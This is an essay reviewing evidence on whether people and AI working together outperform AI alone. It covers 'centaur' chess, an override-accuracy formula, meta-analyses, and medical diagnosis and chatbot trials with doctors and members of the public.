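People in AI safety usually assume that the first claim will stop being true. Kulveit and Hadshar's *Cyborg Periods* (2023) proposes that each field passes through up to three stages, with timing that varies by field. The last column below uses a test that a commenter on the post suggested: how should $1,000 for a project be split between people and AI?

| Period | What performs best | Their examples in 2023 | Best use of $1,000 |
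|---|---|---|---|
| Human | People, with a little help from AI at most | Alignment research, high-level decisions in organisations | All on people |
| Cyborg | People and AI together | Programming, visual art, trading | Some on each |
| AI | AI alone, or a team that does no better | Chess, Go, shogi | All on AI |

The budget test is more relevant to questions about jobs than a freestyle tournament, and it is stricter because it counts the cost of the human's time. A centaur that played ten Elo points better than its engine alone would pass in the tournament but fail the budget test if the operator's pay could buy enough hardware to gain twenty points.

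Kulveit and Hadshar care about the middle period because people with AI can then do more than people ever could before, and still have a say in what happens. They expect it to include much of the most important work on reducing existential risk and many key decisions about deploying AI. Once AI systems are clearly more powerful, it may be too late to change course. They also argue that the order of the transitions matters, and that it would be safer for alignment research to advance faster than AI research in general. They advise practising now, in fields where automation is furthest along, by developing workflows and interfaces and learning where the AI is weak, so that Kasparov's "better process" is in place before the middle period ends.

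The main disagreement is about how long the centaur period lasts. In 2018 Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, found the evidence from chess discouraging. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reproduces the comment, which calls Cowen and others "very irresponsible" for encouraging complacency. Gwern estimated that the period lasted barely a decade in chess, and would have been shorter if anyone had worked seriously on chess engines after Deep Blue. Gwern thought it lasted a year at most in Go, and that the human was a liability afterward.

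A decade is about right for chess, but "liability" goes further than the tournament results do.

A commenter, norswap, replied that one can't generalise so easily from games with limited options and full information to everything people do. Collins, in *A New Useless Class?*, likewise calls it overly simplistic to extrapolate from freestyle chess. Some years later, Gwern answered norswap that in that case Cowen and Kasparov shouldn't have written books generalising from chess when they liked the result.

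This is a fair criticism of Cowen and Kasparov, but Gwern's own inference has the same problem. If chess is a poor guide to other work, it is also a poor guide to how long centaurs will last there. What remains of Gwern's case is that machines keep improving and people improve much more slowly. Chess probably understates how long people will stay useful in other work, because its goal never changes and nothing on the board is hidden. In most jobs, someone has to decide what counts as a good result. The commenter who proposed the budget test made the related point that people who supply preferences and feedback remain valuable even to a well-aligned AI that outperforms them, but wasn't sure which period this belonged to.

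Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses chess much as Gwern does, but only to discuss software engineering. In Briefly's *Anthropic's CEO says we're in the 'centaur phase' of software engineering*, he says demand for engineers may even rise during this phase, but that the phase "may be very brief".

### When a human improves the machine

Another commenter on *Cyborg Periods* argued that a centaur can't be worse than its engine, because the human could always play the engine's move. This is true if the human knows when to do so. If the human's advice is worse than the machine's in 999 cases out of 1,000, the human has to recognise the one exception, and wrongly overriding the machine in other cases can easily do more harm than the exception does good.

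Simple arithmetic gives the condition for overrides to help:

team accuracy = *M* + *s* × (*h* − *m*)

Here *M* is the machine's accuracy over all cases, and *s* is the share of cases in which the human overrides it. In those cases, the human is right with frequency *h* and the machine would have been right with frequency *m*. Only the overridden cases can change the overall accuracy, because the machine's answer stands in the rest.

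Suppose a machine gets 800 cases out of 1,000 right. A human overrides it on 100 cases and gets 60 of them right, where the machine would have got 40. The team gets 820 right in total. Now suppose the human picks the 100 cases at random. The human still gets 60 right, but the machine would have got 80, so the team's total falls to 780. The human is equally accurate on the overridden cases in both examples, but is worse at choosing when to override in the second.

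Improving the machine can have the same effect. If the machine gets 950 cases right overall, including 70 of the 100 that the human overrides, the same human lowers the team's accuracy to 94 per cent. The human could avoid this by overriding less, but would have to notice that the machine had improved, which the F-16 pilots were slow to do.

The last two examples assume that the human and the machine can both be right about the same case, as when two different chess moves both hold a draw. Many questions have only one right answer, so changing a right answer always makes it wrong. If the machine would have been right on 70 of the overridden cases, the human can be right on at most 30, and the team gets at most 91 per cent. On such questions, overriding can raise the team's score only where the machine is wrong more than half the time.

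The second claim fits the same formula. If an expert who is right 70 per cent of the time uses the first machine but overrides it in 300 cases at random, the expert gets 210 of them right, where the machine would have got 240. The team then scores 77 per cent, against 82 per cent for the team with the weaker human, who chose well when to override. Skill in the subject raises *h*, while a good process limits overrides to cases where *m* is low. Experiments are needed to show whether real experts override too much.

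The formula leaves out much of what good centaurs did, because it treats *M* as fixed. A human who coaches an engine, as ZackS did, can improve its answer without ever rejecting it, and most items on Cowen's list are of this kind. The formula also counts all errors as equally serious and ignores how much time the human spends. Ordinary AI benchmarks measure only *M*. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has proposed "centaur evaluations" that would test people and AI together, and these could provide the formula's other values if they also recorded each override.

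### A simulated centaur

Nobody recorded players' overrides of their engines in the freestyle tournaments, but in *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) built an artificial team whose overrides they could control. It paired two neural networks against Stockfish. Maia, which had learned only from human games, stood in for a human rated 1900. Leela Chess Zero had learned only by playing against itself. Neither network searched ahead. When they disagreed on a move, a selector chose between their two moves.

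One selector was a strong version of Stockfish, which scored both moves and took the better one. Another was a network that received the position but not the two moves, and had not been taught the rules of chess. To train it, Shoresh and Loewenstein had the team play games and collected the positions where Maia and Leela disagreed. They played each position out twice, once from each partner's move, with the current selector making the later choices. They then trained the next version on the results and repeated the process.

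They also built an "oracle", which tried both moves against the actual opponent, followed each game to its end and then went back to choose. No real player could do this, but it gives an idea of how much a selector might gain. With Maia and Leela at nearly equal strength, the scores over 1,000 games were as follows, counting a draw as half:

| Who chose the moves | Score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
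| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team, Stockfish selecting with its shallowest search | 0.48 |
| Team, Stockfish selecting at its best | 0.50 |
| Team, trained selector | 0.54 |
| Team, oracle selecting | 0.80 |

The trained selector's gain over Maia alone equals about 100 Elo points. The strongest Stockfish selector would have scored 0.94 by playing its own moves, yet it was less useful as a selector than a network with far less chess knowledge. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, and so chose lines that its weaker partners couldn't follow up. This fits Kasparov's suspicion that strong players make poor operators, although in the experiment the extra strength stopped helping without doing any clear harm.

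The trained selector had also learned something about chess. It gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack. It gave no special weight to the moves that Maia or Leela would play, so it had apparently learned which of the two to choose in each kind of position. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that a human who knew no chess at all would probably fail as a centaur.

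They then paired the same version of Maia with three successively stronger versions of Leela, against stronger opponents. With the smallest gap in strength between the partners, both selectors still beat Leela alone, and this time Stockfish did better than the trained network. With the two larger gaps, neither selector improved on Leela alone. A weaker partner could therefore help a stronger one, but only when the gap was moderate.

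The oracle still produced considerable gains in the most unequal teams, mostly by following Leela and using Maia's moves sparingly. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that the weaker partner offers a few very valuable moves, but that they are hard to find. The oracle's results probably overstate the value of these moves, however, because it chooses them based on how each game will end. It would show a gain even with two equally good players who merely chose different moves, since it could keep whichever line happened to win.

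No people took part, and each selector was trained for one pair of partners against one opponent. The team could only choose between two finished answers, so neither partner could coach the other.

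## Experiments with people who work with AI

Testing the first claim on people requires three scores on the same task: the human's alone, the AI's alone, and the two together. Most experiments don't measure the AI alone. They can show what *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls augmentation, where a person does better with AI than without it, but not synergy, where the team does better than either member alone. If a doctor scores 70 alone and 80 with a program that scores 90 by itself, the program has helped the doctor, but it would have done better without the doctor.

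### What the averages show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It expressed each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. On average, teams of a human and an AI beat humans alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better member working alone by 0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would be at about the 41st percentile of the better member's scores.

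The result depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was stronger alone. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), teams beat their better member by 0.46 when the human was stronger, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was. Only the second figure tests Kasparov's first claim, because his human was weak and his computer strong. The first shows that an expert can gain from a weaker program, which is useful but less surprising.

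Teams also tended to lose on decisions and gain on creating content. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, points out that the overall loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023. Later experiments don't support reading this as a sign that teams were catching up.

In October 2026 the same three researchers published a new analysis, limited to generative AI, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, which produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 peer-reviewed papers. The results were similar to those of the earlier analysis, although it had included almost none of these papers. Teams beat humans alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better member by 0.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

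Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone, so there is plenty of evidence that AI helps people but much less on whether people help AI. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, though mistakes would have to be strongly biased in one direction to produce a gap this large.

The stricter standard is slightly unfair to teams because it compares them with whichever of the human or the AI scored higher, and chance can raise that score. If human, AI and team are equally good, and each average comes from 50 people or runs, the team will seem to fall short by about 0.08 on average. That accounts for less than half of the 0.35.

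Some evidence supported the idea that process matters. Teams did better by both standards when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. But this comes from comparing different experiments, and tasks that divide easily may just be ones where the human and the AI each have something to add.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 result and found that most had neglected to help participants learn, for example by telling them whether their answers were right. Teams did somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback, though the evidence for a difference was tentative. When the AI explained its answers, teams outperformed the better of the human and the AI working alone if participants also got feedback, but did worse than that if they got none. A plausible reason is that explanations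 make wrong answers more convincing as well as right ones, so people need feedback to learn when to distrust an explanation.

Someone who first uses an AI in an experiment and is never told their score has little chance to develop a process. This seriously limits what such an experiment can show about whether a good process can make a weak human useful. Stephen of ZackS, by contrast, had played more than 10,000 engine games before his decisions counted, and he could learn from the result of each one.

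### Doctors with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in late 2023 that gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could consult GPT-4, and half had only their usual reference sources. The doctors with GPT-4 did at most slightly better, and the difference could be due to chance. The median score was 74 per cent for doctors without GPT-4 and 92 per cent for GPT-4 alone.

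The tool could have added 18 points, but the doctors gained almost nothing from it. One proposed explanation was that they didn't know how to prompt it. About a third had never used generative AI.

Several of the same researchers then tried to improve the process in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). They kept the same cases and scoring but gave GPT-4 long instructions to analyse each case independently, set out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, criticise each diagnosis and invite discussion. Seventy doctors took part in the winter of 2024–25, 39 of them still in specialist training. Twenty-seven, chosen at random, saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The other 43 wrote down their answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's opinion.

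| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90 per cent for the AI alone, which appears to be the median.

Both orders of work clearly beat the usual resources. Neither beat the AI alone, but the differences were too small to show that the AI was better. This is a disappointing result for the first claim, because the researchers designed the process specifically to combine the strengths of people and AI.

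The 3-point difference between the two orders could be chance, because the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient's treatment, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. This may be an example of better process, but when the AI is the stronger partner, anything that makes the doctor rely on it more will tend to raise the score. By that logic, the best process might be to leave the doctor out.

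The order also affected the AI. Doctors in the second-opinion group pasted in their own answers along with the case, and the instructions told GPT-4 to disregard them while forming its view, but it didn't always do so. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48 per cent of the second-opinion cases, against 3 per cent when the AI went first. The override formula leaves out this influence because it treats the machine's accuracy as fixed. A second opinion is less useful when it repeats the first because it was influenced by it.

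In the trial, after doctors in the second-opinion group saw the AI's opinion, their score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The 75 per cent baseline comes from that group's own first answers. No doctors took a second look at a case without AI, so some of the improvement may come from thinking again. No group used ordinary GPT-4 either. Everett and colleagues attribute the gains to their design because GPT-4 working alone scored much the same as in the earlier trial. That rules out a better model as the explanation, but the doctors may also have been more practised with AI, since only 8 per cent of them had never used generative AI.

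The written cases supplied every relevant fact, as a chessboard does, whereas in practice a doctor has to ask questions, examine the patient and choose tests. A doctor might contribute more with a real patient, because they would see things the AI could not.

### The public with chatbots

Members of the public are closer to Kasparov's weak human. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants said which conditions might be responsible and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

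Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and searched the conversations to see what the models had suggested to people.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People with chatbots named a relevant condition in their final answers less than 34.5 per cent of the time, compared with somewhat under half for the control group. All the groups were right about what to do roughly 43 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the models alone. These teams failed to meet even the easier standard of doing better than people without a chatbot, since they were worse at naming conditions and no better at deciding what to do.

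The table shows that much of the loss happened before anyone had to judge the AI's advice. The models suggested a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often in conversation than when they were given the full scenario. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The chatbots were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, a chatbot sent one to emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

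The larger loss came afterwards, when people left out relevant conditions that the chatbot had mentioned. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of these were relevant, compared with 39 per cent of the conditions that people finally listed. People were choosing among the suggestions only slightly better than at random. The selectors in Shoresh and Loewenstein's chess teams had the same job, and the trained selector did it well after much practice with its two partners, whereas Bean's participants had one or two attempts.

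This study varied the chatbot but not the way people used it. Pasting in the whole case, as Everett's doctors did, would probably have prevented much of the first loss, and a checklist of symptoms might do the same for patients. The models scored well alone when they received a full description that doctors had written, but a sick person at home has no such description, so "AI alone" is an unusual comparison here. Somebody has to notice the symptoms and report them, so the practical alternative is a chatbot that asks better questions. All three models date from 2024.

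Simulations don't settle whether newer models would do better with real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the scores rose and correlated only weakly with those of the human participants.

### Combining answers without a conversation

People and AI can also form a team without talking to each other. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made from over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone. The article attributes this to people and AI making different mistakes, which tend to cancel out.

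This can work even when the human is weaker than the machine. Suppose two programs answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 32 per cent of questions. If a person who is right 70 per cent of the time settles only those, the team is right 86.4 per cent of the time. The person is less accurate than either program overall, but helps because each program is right only half the time when the two disagree. The person also doesn't have to judge when to override a program, since they decide only when the programs disagree.

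Freestyle players did something similar when they compared engines. The method's weakness is that it assumes the programs' errors are independent. If both programs make the same mistakes, they never disagree, the person never gets a question, and the team stays at 80 per cent. The errors of models trained on much the same text probably fall between independent and identical.

Everett and colleagues describe a method that Wilder and others published in 2020 for training a program to detect the spread of breast cancer in tissue samples. The method trained the program to be most accurate where pathologists were weakest, and to learn when to defer to them.

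The Max Planck result is the best evidence here that adding humans can improve on AI alone, but it supports only part of Kasparov's claim, because the best results came from several people and several models together, and the people were not novices. A hospital would also have to decide whether the extra accuracy was worth paying several doctors for each case.

### Where people still judge better

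The meta-analyses suggest that teams do best where the human is still the stronger partner. In 2026, humans were apparently still stronger at judging plans for AI safety research. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers had scored confidently and at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

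The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the proposal the researchers preferred 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The models' scores have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would pick the preferred proposal 77 per cent of the time. They took a score for each proposal from a randomly chosen researcher in a different discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. On the 50 pairs of proposals where one such researcher had scored both, agreement was 83 per cent.

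Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, performed near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with humans, partly because Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions.

Baig and colleagues did not test researchers working with a model. If a researcher who is right 77 per cent of the time and a model that is right 60 per cent of the time made independent errors, they would agree on 55 per cent of pairs, and the researcher would be right on 83 per cent of those. When they disagreed, the researcher would be right 69 per cent of the time and the model 31 per cent, so the researcher should never switch to the model's answer merely because it differs. The model could still be useful, because the pairs they disagreed on would be the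 ones that deserve a second look or another colleague's opinion.

"Right" here only means agreeing with other researchers, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have been worth the effort. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also objected that neither the humans nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

### Skill against process

None of these studies tests the second claim directly. To do that, researchers would have to recruit people with high and low skill in a subject and randomly assign each person to a better or worse way of working with the same AI. They would also have to define the two processes before seeing the scores, because otherwise "inferior" could just mean whichever process scored lower.

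Everett's trial comes closest to testing Kasparov's law. It specified two orders of work in advance, and in a further analysis, a doctor's years of experience made no significant difference to the score. Krakowski and colleagues found something similar in freestyle chess, where a player's ordinary rating hardly mattered. But every participant in Everett's trial was a licensed doctor and nearly all worked in internal medicine, so the range of skill was narrow, and years of experience are a poor measure of skill.

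Goh's trial with doctors and Bean's trial with members of the public are hard to compare because they used different cases, scoring and models. In both trials, participants could use a chatbot as they liked, and neither trial gave them a better process. The doctors gained little, while the members of the public did worse than the control group on one measure.

*AutoAnalysis* found that people recruited through online crowdwork sites gained less from AI than other participants did. If crowdworkers tend to know less about the task, this counts slightly against the idea that weak humans make good partners. But the crowdworkers may also have been less motivated or had different tasks.

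A proper test would probably have to be large. With 70 doctors, Everett's trial could reliably detect a difference of 10 points between processes. The number of participants needed grows with the inverse square of the difference to be detected, so confirming the 3-point difference found between the trial's two orders would take nearly 800.
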